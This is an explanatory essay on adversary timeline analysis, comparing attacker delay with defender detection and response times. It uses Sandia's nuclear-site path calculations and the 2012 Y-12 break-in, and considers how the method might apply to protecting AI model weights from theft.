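# Adversary timeline analysis: whether delay exceeds detection plus response

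## What the timeline compares: delay, detection and response

Adversary timeline analysis judges a defence by comparing the estimated time an attacker needs to finish an attack with the estimated time the defender needs to notice and stop it. Engineers who protect nuclear sites developed the method for fences, doors and guards, and it passed into computer security in the 1990s. It might also be used to protect advanced AI models. Anyone who copies such a model's file has the model, so the companies that train these models have reason to want an outside examiner to certify that a given kind of attacker would need longer to get the file out than the defender would need to stop the attack. Whether an examiner could honestly certify this depends first on exactly what the times measure, and then on where the estimates come from.

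### Two clocks

*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US Department of Defense design criteria for electronic security systems that a later edition has replaced, works through an example break-in. The intruder climbs a fence in eight to ten seconds and runs across open ground at ten feet per second. He spends one to two minutes getting through a door, window or wall of the building, two to four more on a hardened door inside, and three minutes at work in the room he came for. The document puts the total at 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the midpoints of the ranges if the open ground is 600 feet wide. The figures are round numbers for illustration and should not be taken as measurements.

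That total is the time the attacker needs. The defender's time starts later, when an alarm goes off. The signal travels to a control room, where an operator looks at a camera picture and decides whether the cause is a person or an animal. If it is a person, the operator calls the guards, who collect their weapons, start a vehicle, drive over and take up positions in sufficient numbers before they confront the burglar. The department tested two response times with the same walls, doors and burglar. The burglar can finish what he came to do if the guards take eleven minutes, but they can intervene if they take five.

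The defender's clock starts at the first alarm that leads to a correct assessment and a call to the response force. This is the rule in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), by instructors at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that teaches the method to protection specialists from other countries. If the operator mistakes a burglar for a fox, the clock does not start, even if the sensor worked well. Slides from Sandia (2024) state this as "no assessment = no detection". The same slides list the rates of nuisance and false alarms next to the operator's task. These rates matter because an operator who has dismissed twenty foxes in one night is likely to dismiss a burglar too.

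### Why only the remaining delay counts

The department's criteria pair most of the obstacles with a sensor. *UFC 4-021-02NF* puts a detection system on the fence, contacts on both doors and a motion sensor in the last room. This example assumes that the fence sensor reacts when the burglar touches the fence, and that the door contacts react only when a door gives way. The guards' time runs from the alarm to their arrival and includes the operator's check. Under these assumptions, arithmetic on the department's figures gives the following results.

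| First valid alarm | Delay still ahead of the burglar | Guards need 5 minutes | Guards need 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He touches the fence | 8 min 39 s | 3 min 39 s to spare | 2 min 21 s late |
| The building door gives way | 6 min | 1 min to spare | 5 min late |
| The inner door gives way | 3 min | 2 min late | 8 min late |

If the guards are five minutes away, the building door is the last place where an alarm gives them time to arrive before the intruder finishes. This is the critical detection point, and an alarm at or before it is called timely. If the guards are eleven minutes away, the site has no such point. It would need closer guards or doors that take longer to get through. Better sensors would not help, because even with a perfect fence alarm the guards would arrive more than two minutes too late.

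Delay before the first valid alarm doesn't help the defender because no guards are on the way yet. In the bottom row, the burglar spends three minutes breaking through the hardened inner door before the alarm. Even if the door held for thirty minutes, the guards would still arrive two minutes late. A sensor that reacted to the first blow on the door would give them six minutes, one more than they need, so improving the sensor is the cheap fix. The International Atomic Energy Agency explains in its 2021 handbook on protecting nuclear facilities that delay can occur before detection, but only delay after the first detection helps the response, and that every barrier eventually gives way. Sandia's slides include the statement "There is no delay without detection," and *PPS Design* (2025), the US National Nuclear Security Administration's workshop slides on protecting research reactors, lists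 "delay after detection" first among its principles for barriers.

An unwatched wall may still deter a burglar. Sandia's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* acknowledges this but leaves deterrence out of its model. That seems right because, as the IAEA notes, the absence of attacks on a site doesn't prove that the site deters anyone. If a door holds between the sensor's signal and the operator's verdict, that delay does count, provided the verdict is correct. Barriers that an operator has to switch on, such as the foams and obscurants on Sandia's list, add delay only after the verdict.

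Detection comes too late if the burglar can leave before the guards arrive. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, warned security managers that alarm devices alone do not protect anything. He advised them to establish the response time first, then identify the layers of defence, measure the delay they provide, and compare the two. A late alarm may still help the police or the insurer, but it does not prevent the loss.

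The test is whether the delay remaining at the first valid alarm exceeds the time the defender needs from then on. That time includes the operator's check of the alarm, which the Defense Department's criteria count as part of detection and Sandia counts as part of "response force time", making that time longer than the guards' journey. Either works if the analyst counts the check once. An analyst who leaves it out can get the wrong answer. With a 90-second check added to the guards' five minutes, the alarm at the building door, which had a minute to spare, comes half a minute late. Counting the check as detection is neater, because detection time then runs from the start of the attack until the defender knows it is an attack, and response time runs from that point until the attack stops.

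Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. Sandia and the IAEA account for this by multiplying the probability that enough guards arrive in time by the probability that those guards then prevail. The timeline comparison covers only the first probability.

A door's delay time depends on who attacks it. A man with a crowbar and a team with explosives would take different total times to get through the same building. Nuclear regulators therefore set a design basis threat before anyone times anything. This is an official description of the attackers' numbers, tools, skills and inside help. Without that description, a figure such as 8 minutes 39 seconds has no definite meaning.

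### Two ways of writing the comparison

Sandia developed the physical-security version of the analysis in the 1970s for nuclear sites. It assigns a probability of detection to each point on the attacker's path where a sensor might pick him up. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) defines this as the probability that the sensor reacts multiplied by the probability that the assessment is correct. The path calculation combines these probabilities up to the critical detection point to give a probability of interruption.

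The computer security version of the comparison treats detection as a length of time. Schwartau, an American writer on information security, states it as P > D + R, where P is the protection time (the delay, counted from the start of the attack), D is the detection time and R is the response time, which he calls reaction. He dates the underlying model to 1994 in his slides on *Analogue Network Security* and published the formulas in *Time-based security explained* (1998).

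When all the times are known, the two forms agree. At the moment of detection the attacker has used D of the total delay P, so P − D remains. This remaining delay must exceed the response time, so P − D > R. Adding D to both sides gives Schwartau's inequality, P > D + R.

Sandia's form and Schwartau's network form differ when detection can fail altogether. If a sensor detects nine burglars in ten immediately and misses the tenth, D is close to zero for the nine but has no value for the tenth, so an average over all ten is meaningless. In Sandia's form, the probability of interruption is 0.9 if enough delay lies behind the sensor. In Schwartau's symbols, this is the probability that D is less than P − R. The network form gives a yes or no, which is easier to explain to a manager, but someone has to supply and defend a single value of D. That difference could be decisive for a certificate,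 because an examiner who writes "detection within ten minutes" is making a claim about every attack, including those that nobody noticed.

### Sabotage, theft and copying

So far the timeline has ended when the burglar finishes his work in the room. That is correct for a saboteur, because whether he escapes makes no difference to the damage, but a thief must also get out with the goods. Sandia's instructors therefore treat sabotage as a one-way path and theft as a two-way path. Their *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* points out that this multiplies the thief's options. If there are ten ways in, each with ten ways out, the analyst has a hundred paths to consider.

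The thief's way out gives the defender additional delay, though often not much. The burglar in the Defense Department's example has already broken the doors, so if he runs and climbs as fast with his load as without it, leaving takes him only another 69 seconds. The guards who were two minutes late at the inner door are still 51 seconds late. Sandia's instructors describe a stricter goal of interrupting the thief before he moves the target, so that only the way in counts. This gives up the extra delay but cuts the modelling work by at least half.

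Physical theft has two further features that help the owner. First, the goods are missing, so a stock check will reveal the loss even if every sensor failed. Nuclear sites rely on this. The IAEA describes records of all material on a site, daily checks, and instruments that can detect unauthorized changes in the material. Second, the goods remain a single object, which the police can look for and bring back. The IAEA has separate guidance on locating and recovering material that has escaped control.

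After a thief copies a file, the owner still has it, so a stock check finds nothing missing. The theft can be detected only if someone notices the copying, and intruders have copied a great deal without anyone noticing. A writer for the RSA Conference, a computer security trade event, recalls in an undated article that the hackers who broke into OPM, the US government's personnel office, apparently went undetected for more than a year. The writer adds that North Korean hackers took large volumes of files and films from a network and remained undiscovered until they made their presence obvious. If detection takes a year, no plausible protection time will exceed detection plus response.

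Police also cannot recover a stolen file the way they can recover a stolen painting, because the disk they seize holds only one copy and they cannot know how many others exist.

Schwartau himself warns that time-based security does not apply equally to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). He writes that breaches of each happen in different ways and over different periods, so a defender has to measure them separately. An attack on availability does harm for as long as it lasts, so even a late response limits the damage. A late response to a confidentiality breach cannot protect data that has already been copied, although it may protect the next file.

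### Model weights and the cluster that holds them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights and a comparatively small program to run them has the model. Developers train and run their largest models on clusters, which are large groups of computers with specialised chips and fast connections that work together on one job. Weights locked away like a bank's gold would be useless, because a model can run only when its weights are in the memory of machines that are switched on and connected to other machines.

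An attacker might target the cluster or the weights. If the attacker destroys machines or corrupts a training run, the developer may lose months and a great deal of money, but it can buy new machines and return to an earlier saved version of the model. The developer cannot undo the theft of the weights. The thief can run the model on his own computers, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor close his account. He can also train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on to others. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy the way it could make a leaked password useless by changing it.

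This holds only for weights the developer means to keep secret, since some developers publish theirs. A stolen copy loses value as better models appear, and a thief without enough chips may get little use out of it. For the timeline, "final" means only that no later response undoes the copying.

For weights, the attacker's timeline ends when the last part of the file leaves the owner's control, and no pursuit follows. When it starts is harder to say. Security Level 5 is a proposed grade of protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable states. The attacker at that level is a foreign intelligence service, which may spend months inside a network before it touches the file. Nearly all of that time comes before the first valid alarm, so it does not count as delay. If the alarm comes only when the file begins to move, the defender's remaining delay is the time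 the transfer takes.

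## A pump in a nuclear plant: Sandia's path calculation

Unlike the sensors in the Defense Department's example, real ones sometimes miss an intruder, so Sandia's instructors calculate a probability of interruption for each route an attacker might take. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* illustrates the calculation with a saboteur who wants to destroy a pump in a high-security area of a nuclear plant.

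To reach the pump, the saboteur must get through a fence, the outer door of a building, a wall and an inner door. The fence and both doors have sensors. At the wall, detection depends on staff hearing the noise. A water pressure alarm goes off when the pump fails, so staff always learn of the sabotage eventually. The guards need 120 seconds from the alarm, including the time the operator takes to check it. The instructors made up the figures for teaching.

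| What the saboteur does | Delay | Chance that the site detects him | Delay still ahead of him afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through the fence | 6 s | 0.1 | 308 s |
| Breaks the outer door | 84 s | 0.6 | 224 s |
| Breaks through the wall | 120 s | 0.7 | 104 s |
| Breaks the inner door | 84 s | 0.9 | 20 s |
| Destroys the pump | 20 s | 1.0 | 0 s |

The last column is based on the cautious assumption that the site detects the saboteur only at the end of each task, after the fence or door has been breached.

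### The last useful alarm

To find the critical detection point, the analyst starts at the pump and adds up the delays outwards until the total exceeds the guards' 120 seconds. The pump's 20 seconds and the inner door's 84 make only 104. Adding the wall's 120 brings the total to 224, which is enough. The last alarm that gives the guards time to stop the saboteur is therefore the one that sounds as the outer door gives way. If the first alarm comes when he breaks through the wall, the guards arrive 16 seconds after he has wrecked the pump.

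The analyst then works inwards from the fence and asks how likely it is that at least one of the useful sensors catches the saboteur. It is easiest to start with the chance that they all miss him. The fence sensor misses him nine times in ten and the outer door's sensors miss him four times in ten, so both miss him with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The probability of interruption is the remainder, 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. For any path the formula is:

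P_I = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_c)

Here P_I is the probability of interruption, P₁, P₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the sensors in the order the attacker meets them, and P_c is the detection probability at the critical detection point. The formula excludes sensors beyond that point.

Total delay overstates the time the guards have, because it includes delay that passes before anyone knows about the attack. The saboteur needs 314 seconds and the guards need 120, so a manager who compared only those figures would see more than three minutes to spare and think the pump was safe. The comparison is still useful as a first check, because a site can't succeed if its total delay is shorter than its response time.

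The probability of detection alone is just as misleading. It is 1 on this path because the pressure alarm never fails, and 0.989 even without that alarm. But it includes alarms that come too late to stop the saboteur, as those from the three best detectors do. The saboteur still destroys the pump in 36 attacks out of 100.

The calculation also shows that a well-informed saboteur would take as long as he needs to avoid detection until he passes the critical detection point, and then move as fast as he can without worrying about noise. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* includes a variant in which he uses a stolen credential at the outer door. This takes him 20 seconds instead of the 84 he needs to break the door, but the site now detects him there nine times in ten, and the probability of interruption rises to 0.91. The 64 seconds he saves don't help him because they come before the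 alarm.

The result also depends on when a sensor is assumed to react. The instructors let the analyst place each detection at the beginning, middle or end of the delay, and they defend the end as the conservative choice. That seems harsh at the wall, where staff would probably hear a man while he is breaking through. If they notice him halfway through, he still has 164 seconds of work ahead, the wall becomes the critical detection point, and the probability of interruption is 0.892. The change in assumption raises the probability by about 0.25 with no change to the site itself.

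### What each improvement buys

The instructors then cut the guards' response time from 120 seconds to 40, increase the time needed to destroy the pump from 20 seconds to 50, and raise the probability of detection at the outer door from 0.6 to 0.9. Together, these changes raise the probability of interruption to 0.9973. The instructors remark that the site probably doesn't need all three. Applying their rule to each change alone and to each pair gives the other rows of this table.

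| Change | Last useful alarm | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outer door | 0.64 |
| Faster guards | Wall | 0.892 |
| Tougher pump | Wall | 0.892 |
| Better detection at the outer door | Outer door | 0.91 |
| Faster guards and better detection | Wall | 0.973 |
| Tougher pump and better detection | Wall | 0.973 |
| Faster guards and tougher pump | Inner door | 0.989 |
| All three | Inner door | 0.9973 |

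The course exercises on a fictional research reactor require students to reach at least 0.94. By that standard, the pump would need two of the changes, and any two would be enough.

Faster guards and a tougher pump both raise the score by making a later alarm useful, so the score rises in jumps. Cutting the guards' response time from 120 seconds to 105 doesn't change it. At 103 seconds the alarm at the wall becomes timely and the score goes from 0.64 to 0.892, where it stays until the response time falls below 20 seconds. The instructors' runs at 60, 80 and 100 seconds all give 0.892. A site that could afford only one of these changes would waste most of the money it spent on getting the response time down to 40 seconds, because a 17-second cut would give the same score.

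The figure of 0.9973 may be too precise, because the formula multiplies the chances of a miss, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. If the same operator judges every alarm, or every sensor depends on the same cable, one failure can prevent detection along the whole path. If this happens in one attack out of fifty, the probability of interruption cannot exceed 0.98, however good the sensors are. The instructors tell analysts to lower their figures where such a common weakness exists. The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee shows how much can go wrong between a sensor detecting an intruder and an operator judging the alarm correctly.

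### When the times vary

A door that takes 84 seconds on average may take one man 60 seconds and another 110. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, dealt with this variation from the outset. Bennett, who worked at Sandia, designed the method to run on a hand-held calculator. A year later, *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) provided programs that stored the inputs, so an analyst could change one figure without re-entering the rest.

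The analyst enters an average time and a standard deviation, which measures how widely times spread around the average, for each task and for the guards' response. EASI assumes the times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. It then calculates the probability that the attacker's remaining delay after an alarm exceeds the response time, rather than classing the alarm as simply in time or too late.

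For the pump, a reasonable standard deviation is 30 percent of each average, the figure Sandia's instructors use in one of their exercises. When the alarm at the wall goes off, an average of 104 seconds of delay remain and the guards need an average of 120, so they are 16 seconds short. The standard deviations are 25.2 seconds for the inner door, 6 for the pump and 36 for the guards. Standard deviations of independent times combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here 44.4 seconds. The shortfall is 0.36 of that, which on a bell curve leaves a 36 percent chance that the guards arrive in time. The same steps for every alarm give the following results, assuming that the operator always gets through to the guards.

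| Where the site first detects the saboteur | Chance of this | Chance that the guards are then in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.100 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| Outer door | 0.540 | 0.966 | 0.521 |
| Wall | 0.252 | 0.359 | 0.090 |
| Inner door | 0.097 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The products add up to about 0.71, compared with 0.64 when the times are fixed. The increase comes from alarms at the wall, after which the guards sometimes arrive in time. They also sometimes arrive too late after an alarm at the outer door, but this lowers the total by less than the wall raises it.

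The spread can also lower the score. If the guards need 100 seconds instead of 120, the alarm at the wall leaves them four seconds to spare, and the calculation with fixed times counts that alarm in full and gives 0.892. With a 30 percent spread, that margin gives them little better than an even chance of arriving in time, and the score is about 0.77. The fixed-time score is therefore too low when an alarm comes slightly too late and too high when it comes just in time.

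In Bennett and Sasser's own example, a saboteur crosses a yard under a camera that has a 30% chance of detecting him, then breaks through two locked doors whose sensors have a 97% chance. The guards need four minutes to respond, and the operator has a 90% chance of reaching them. The probability of interruption is only 35%, because when the first door gives way the saboteur has on average 3.6 minutes of work left, less than the guards need. A camera with an 80% chance of detecting him would raise the probability of interruption to 75%. Keeping the old camera and halving the response time to two minutes would raise it to 91%, because the guards could then respond in time to an alarm from the first door.

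Sandia's later course uses VEASI ("Very-simplified" EASI), which goes back to fixed times. The instructors explain that analysts seldom have enough data to know how delay times are distributed, and that VEASI is closer to the software written for the US Department of Energy. To compensate, they tell students to enter a response time that the guards can meet reliably, which is normally longer than the average. If the guards in the pump example meet their 120 seconds nearly every time, their average is lower and the true figure is better than 0.71.

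When the calculation uses fixed times, a small increase in response time can sharply lower the probability of interruption. In the second example in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, an intruder takes 9.7 minutes to cut a fence, run to a building, open a door, run to a second door, open it and set off an explosive. Only the doors have sensors. The first door's sensor has a 0.6 probability of detecting him when he has 6.5 minutes left, and the second door's has a 0.9 probability when he has one minute left. The probability of interruption is 0.6 if the guards need four, five or six minutes to respond, and zero if they need seven.

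A real site's score would fall more gradually if its guards became a minute slower. With a 30 percent spread on all the times, the score is about 0.35 at six minutes and 0.26 at seven. The sudden drop without that spread is still a useful warning that the whole score depends on one sensor with half a minute of margin. The instructors' remedy is a vibration sensor on the fence that detects the intruder nine times in ten. This raises the score to 0.96 for guards who take up to six minutes, and to 0.9 for guards who take seven or eight.

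### All the ways in

So far the attacker has had only one route. If the outer door is too well watched, he may try the wall beside it, and the money spent on the door's sensors will have achieved little. Sandia's instructors therefore have students draw an adversary sequence diagram, a chart of the ways through a site. Students stack the areas around the target from "off site" at the top to the target at the bottom. Between each pair of neighboring areas, they list everything an attacker could go through, over or under, such as gates, doors, walls, ducts, tunnels and even a helicopter's flight path. A route is any line from top to bottom that crosses one item from each list.

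The number of routes grows quickly as layers are added. From the outside in, the sample site in the course has a gate and a fence; two portals and a fenced strip with sensors; two doors and an outer wall; a door and a wall around an inner room; a door and a wall around the target's enclosure; and a vault in the floor. An attacker takes one way through each layer, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 72 routes. If the enclosure shares a wall with the main part of the building, he can skip the inner room, which adds 18 more. At each point he may also choose between force, stealth and deceit.

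Software runs the pump calculation on all of these routes and uses the lowest probability of interruption as the score for the whole site. The instructors justify this by assuming that the attacker knows every sensor, delay and response time and makes the same calculation himself. Few burglars could, but the assumption seems fair for the intelligence service at Security Level 5.

In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath tested how much knowing the layout and sensors helps an attacker. They simulated 100,000 attacks for each combination of conditions on a fictional nuclear institute whose guards need about 700 seconds to respond. The average probability of interruption was 0.86 when the attacker chose his route at random and 0.83 when he knew the layout and sensors and took the weakest route. An insider lowered it to 0.81 by removing detection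 on that route, to 0.77 by removing delay, and to 0.73 by removing both.

Full knowledge gained the attacker only three points, less than half the usual variation between simulated attacks. This is probably because the institute's routes are about equally well protected, which is what a designer aims for. The gap would be much larger at a site with one neglected door. The two researchers also estimated the cost of the detection equipment by multiplying supplier prices by five to allow for nuclear-grade quality. Some designs costing about $28,000 reached 0.98 and others at the same price reached only 0.6, while a well-chosen design reached 0.98 for about $19,000.

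The calculation finds only the weakest route on the diagram. The instructors warn that their software cannot discover a path if the analyst has left out one of its doors or walls, or did not think of the attack method. An analyst of a building can at least check the floor plan by walking round the building. Examining a computing cluster would be harder, since nobody can list software flaws that have not been found. The instructors also advise that if all the weakest paths have very high probabilities of interruption, the analyst should first suspect the input figures.

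### Whether the guards win

Sandia multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization, P_N. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines P_N as the share of fights the guards would win if the same fight took place many times. The guards win if they kill or capture the attacker or make him run away.

The instructors illustrate this with coins. One guard and one attacker shoot at each other, and each shot hits half the time. If both miss, they shoot again. Otherwise the guard alone hits, the attacker alone hits, or both hit, and these three outcomes are equally likely. The guard's side counts two of them as wins, because a dead attacker cannot finish his task even if the guard also died. The probability of neutralization is therefore two thirds.

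The product of the two probabilities is the effectiveness of the whole system:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If the pump's guards had the same probability of neutralization as the coin-tossing guard, two thirds, the effectiveness would be 0.64 × 0.667, or about 0.43. With that probability, even a site that detected every attack at the fence would stop no more than two attacks in three.

The result can decide whether a plant may operate. According to the course, a national authority typically sets two levels of effectiveness. It licenses sites above the higher level and gives a conditional licence to sites between the two, which may have to take temporary measures while they carry out a plan to reduce the risk. Such a licence is close to the certificate that a developer of AI models might want, and it certifies effectiveness, which covers more than timing.

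The instructors teach students to calculate P_I from the path, take P_N from a simple model of the fight, and multiply the two, though they call this method "now-discredited" on their own slide. The formula is sound if P_N is the chance of winning the particular fight that follows the interruption. The problem is that the two factors come from separate models. A path records which obstacles the attackers defeat and how, but the fight also depends on what each attacker is doing at each moment, which of them wait for the others, and how much equipment they carry. The simple model leaves these out and uses mainly numbers, weapons and arrival times.

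A single value of P_N may also not hold throughout one path. Guards who set out at the fence alarm have 84 seconds more to take up positions at the pump than guards who set out when the outer door gives way, so they should win more often. The slides do not state why the method fell from favour, but these gaps seem reason enough. US analysts now write a detailed scenario around a weak path, run it in simulations or exercises, and take the effectiveness directly from the results. The course keeps the simpler path calculation because its students do not have time for the full process.

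A later Sandia study, *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility* (Cipiti, Parks and colleagues, 2020), shows how far timing and effectiveness can differ. It modelled a hypothetical plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel that keeps its most attractive material in a hardened basement vault. Ten responders were on site, and two police officers could arrive within ten minutes. The probability of interruption was 0.99 in every scenario.

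Even so, the guards' success varied a great deal. They prevented theft by six or fewer outsiders at least 75 percent of the time, but did much worse when an insider had hidden material for the attackers in advance or when the attackers came to sabotage the plant.

The study then improved the design in three stages. The first added mantraps, small rooms with a door at each end, and changed the guards' tactics. The second moved outdoor patrols inside the building. The third added sensors beyond the perimeter, rough ground to slow runners, and protected firing positions. After the third stage, the guards won at least 90 percent of the time in every scenario, against as many as eight attackers. Timing was already close to perfect before these changes, so most of the gain must have come from where the guards stood and how they fought.

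### Where the numbers come from

Bennett wrote in 1977 that the usefulness of his method depends on the analyst's ability to identify the significant attack sequences and to get data that fit them. Sandia's course supplies a database of detection and delay values for common sensors and barriers. Some of these come from laboratory and field experiments, and others are engineers' judgements. The instructors insist that analysts replace them with figures for their own site, obtained where possible by testing there, for example with mock attacks.

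Sandia's own material shows how much a single input can change the result. The variant with the stolen credential gives the site a 0.9 chance of detecting it, but doesn't specify what checks the credential. An exercise data sheet gives a guard's visual check of an identity card a chance of 0.5, and an example from the database gives a check of a picture badge a chance of 0.1. The pump's probability of interruption is 0.91 with a detection chance of 0.9, as before, but falls to 0.55 with 0.5 and to 0.19 with 0.1. Stealing a credential could therefore be a mistake or the saboteur's best option, depending on which figure is right.

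Analysts should take response times from field trials or from estimates of how the guards would perform, and the instructors acknowledge that the uncertainty can be large. The reactor exercise assumes that the guards arrive in three minutes on average. According to a note beside this figure, it is there only to make the probability of interruption greater than zero. At a real site with slower guards, students would have found that no sensor made any difference.

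The design basis threat determines which of these values the analyst uses. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* lists separate delays and detection chances for hand tools, power tools, explosives, small arms, anti-tank weapons and vehicles. The "Terrorist on Foot" in the course carries all of these except a vehicle. Explosives get him through a wall faster, but if he tries to bluff his way past a checkpoint, a thorough bag search has a 45 percent chance of finding them and a cursory search has a 10 percent chance. The analyst has to assume that the attacker uses the quickest method his equipment allows.

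Every design basis threat includes insiders, and the instructors analyse an insider acting alone on separate worksheets, because he can bypass some of the protection with the access he already has. If the official description of the threat is too mild, all the times are wrong together. Suppose the pump's saboteur brings better tools or more practice and does everything twice as fast. He now needs 157 seconds, still 37 more than the guards need to respond. But when the outer door gives way he has only 112 seconds of work left, so the last useful alarm is the one at the fence, which detects him one time in ten. The probability of interruption falls from 0.64 to 0.1, although the sensors, walls and guards are unchanged.

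## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Sandia's instructors made up the detection figures for the pump, but a break-in on 28 July 2012 tested a real site's figures. Three peace activists with bolt cutters entered the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the department, had hired one company to operate Y-12 and another to guard it. The site's security budget that year was about $150 million.

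The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli, a 63-year-old Catholic layman, and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old house painter. They wanted to protest nuclear weapons by marking the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, the site's main uranium store, with paint and human blood. According to Schlosser's *Break-In at Y-12* (2015), they had planned this for more than a year. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that Walli had left prison in January after serving eight months for an earlier trespass at Y-12, and that Boertje-Obed had about 40 arrests.

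### Four fences

The activists crossed four chain-link fences, and the one on the wooded ridge behind the site had no sensors. At a hearing, Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman explained that sensors there would mean guarding acres and acres of land (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

The other three fences stood close together around the protected area. The outer and inner ones had barbed wire on top, and the middle one, about 20 feet from the others, had fibre-optic motion sensors and taut sensor cables. This description comes from Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, an extract from a book by the journalist Dan Zak. In an affidavit quoted in Oak Ridge Today's *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms* (2012), a federal agent said that the three intruders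 set off numerous alarms and sensors between the fences.

The official timeline is secret. The 2:30 start time below comes from Schlosser, and the other clock times come from Zak. The account of the guards' actions comes mainly from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

| Time | The activists | The guards |
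|---|---|---|
| About 2:30 | Set out on foot from a church beyond the ridge | Have no sensor that could warn them |
| About 4:15 | Are past the outer fence and start on the middle one | Receive alarms; one officer points a camera at the area and misses the intruders, another silences an alarm without looking outside |
| 4:29 | Are through the inner fence, 75 feet from the building | Have not challenged them |
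| 4:29 to 4:35 | Paint slogans, pour blood and hammer on the wall | Hear the hammering and take it for maintenance work |
| 4:35 | Walk up to a patrol vehicle and surrender | Have one officer on the scene |
| A few minutes later | Are still taking things out of their backpacks | Take control once a supervisor arrives |

Rice told the Center for Public Integrity, for *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*, that cutting through all four fences took about 15 minutes. She said the three then waited at the uranium store for about 15 more before a guard came, more than twice as long as in Zak's account. The difference hardly matters for the comparison, because Poneman told Congress that guards should have arrived within one or two minutes of the alarms.

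### Where the twenty minutes went

By Zak's timings, the activists needed about 14 minutes to get from the space behind the outer fence to the asphalt around the building. If the guards had arrived within the two minutes Poneman described, they would have met the activists at the middle fence with 12 minutes to spare, so the design allowed ample time to respond.

About 20 minutes passed between the first alarms and the arrival of the patrol vehicle, and nearly all of that was detection time. Nobody at Y-12 knew the site had intruders until the officer in the vehicle saw them, and he told the inspector general's staff that he noticed them only when they approached his vehicle. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the guards were responding to what they took for a maintenance crew banging on the walls, whereas an NNSA official wrote that the alarms had prompted the patrol. In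 both accounts, the officer drove over to find out what was going on. Detection time ended and response time began when he arrived. He told Oak Ridge Today that he was then alone with the three intruders for three to five minutes.

The guards could have identified the intrusion much earlier. When an officer inside the building turned a movable camera on the alarmed zone, two of the activists had already passed the outer fence and were cutting the next one. The camera showed them, but the officer didn't notice them. Site rules allowed only fixed cameras for checking alarms, partly because an intruder can watch a movable camera and avoid it. Breaking that rule doesn't explain the failure, since this camera was pointing the right way. The fixed camera that should have covered the spot had been out of order for about six months.

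Y-12's procedure for broken equipment called for an officer to go and look if a camera was out. The inspector general's staff found that the site relied far too much on such "compensatory measures", and the timeline suggests why they are a poor substitute. An operator can check a camera picture in seconds, but an officer needs minutes to reach the place, and the defender loses that time.

The activists did everything they came to do without trying to reach the uranium. Poneman said many more layers of security lay between the fences and the material, and the delay those layers provide is secret, so outsiders can't work out whether thieves would have had time to get in and out. Saboteurs would have needed less time. The Center for Public Integrity points out that the hammering could have come from a squad fixing explosives to the wall.

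During construction, NNSA had dropped a plan for an extra barrier around the building. Some officials told the inspector general's staff that this was to save money, and another thought the building was strong enough without it. The barrier would have counted as delay because it would have come after the first alarm. But to change the outcome, it would have had to hold the activists longer than the guards took to work out what the alarm meant. That took 20 minutes, and might have taken longer if the activists had not used a hammer.

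### One weak factor

The chance of detection at a single point is the product of sensing and assessment, and protection engineers often add transmission as a third factor:

P_D = P_S × P_T × P_A

The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of sensing (P_S), of the sensor's signal reaching the operator (P_T), and of assessment (P_A). At Y-12 the sensors reacted, and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but assessment failed, which makes the product zero.

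Some invented figures show how much an operator's disbelief in alarms reduces the chance of detection. Suppose the sensors at each of three fences react to an intruder 95% of the time, the signal gets through 99% of the time, and the operator judges the alarm correctly 90% of the time. The chance of detection at each fence is then 0.85, and the chance that at least one of the three detects the intruder is above 0.99. If the operator believes only one genuine alarm in 20, the chance falls to 0.047 at each fence and about 0.13 for the three together. Perfect sensors and cables would raise the chance at each fence only to 0.05. The 0.13 is too high because it assumes that the operator judges each alarm independently. An operator who thinks a squirrel set off the first alarm is likely to think the same of the next two, and the chance of detection with three fences is then little more than with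 one, about 0.05.

The formula also doesn't show that raising P_S can lower P_A, because a more sensitive sensor detects more animals as well as more intruders. In an interview for The Daily Beast's *How 3 Senior Citizens Almost Stole Nukes*, Zak spoke of a culture of tolerating more than 1,000 false alarms a day. If that figure is right for Y-12, an alarm went off about every minute and a half, and spending two minutes on each would have taken 33 hours of work a day. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told Congress that the guards had become somewhat numb.

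Several alarms close together set 28 July apart, and some came from a fence that someone was cutting. Poneman expected this pattern to bring the guards out immediately. However, *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (Huotari, 2012) describes an NNSA letter that threatened to end the operating company's contract and called the site's plans for responding to multiple alarms inadequate. The guards could also attribute the hammering to maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. Managers replied that a procedure existed for approving such work, and the inspector general's staff could not reconcile the two accounts.

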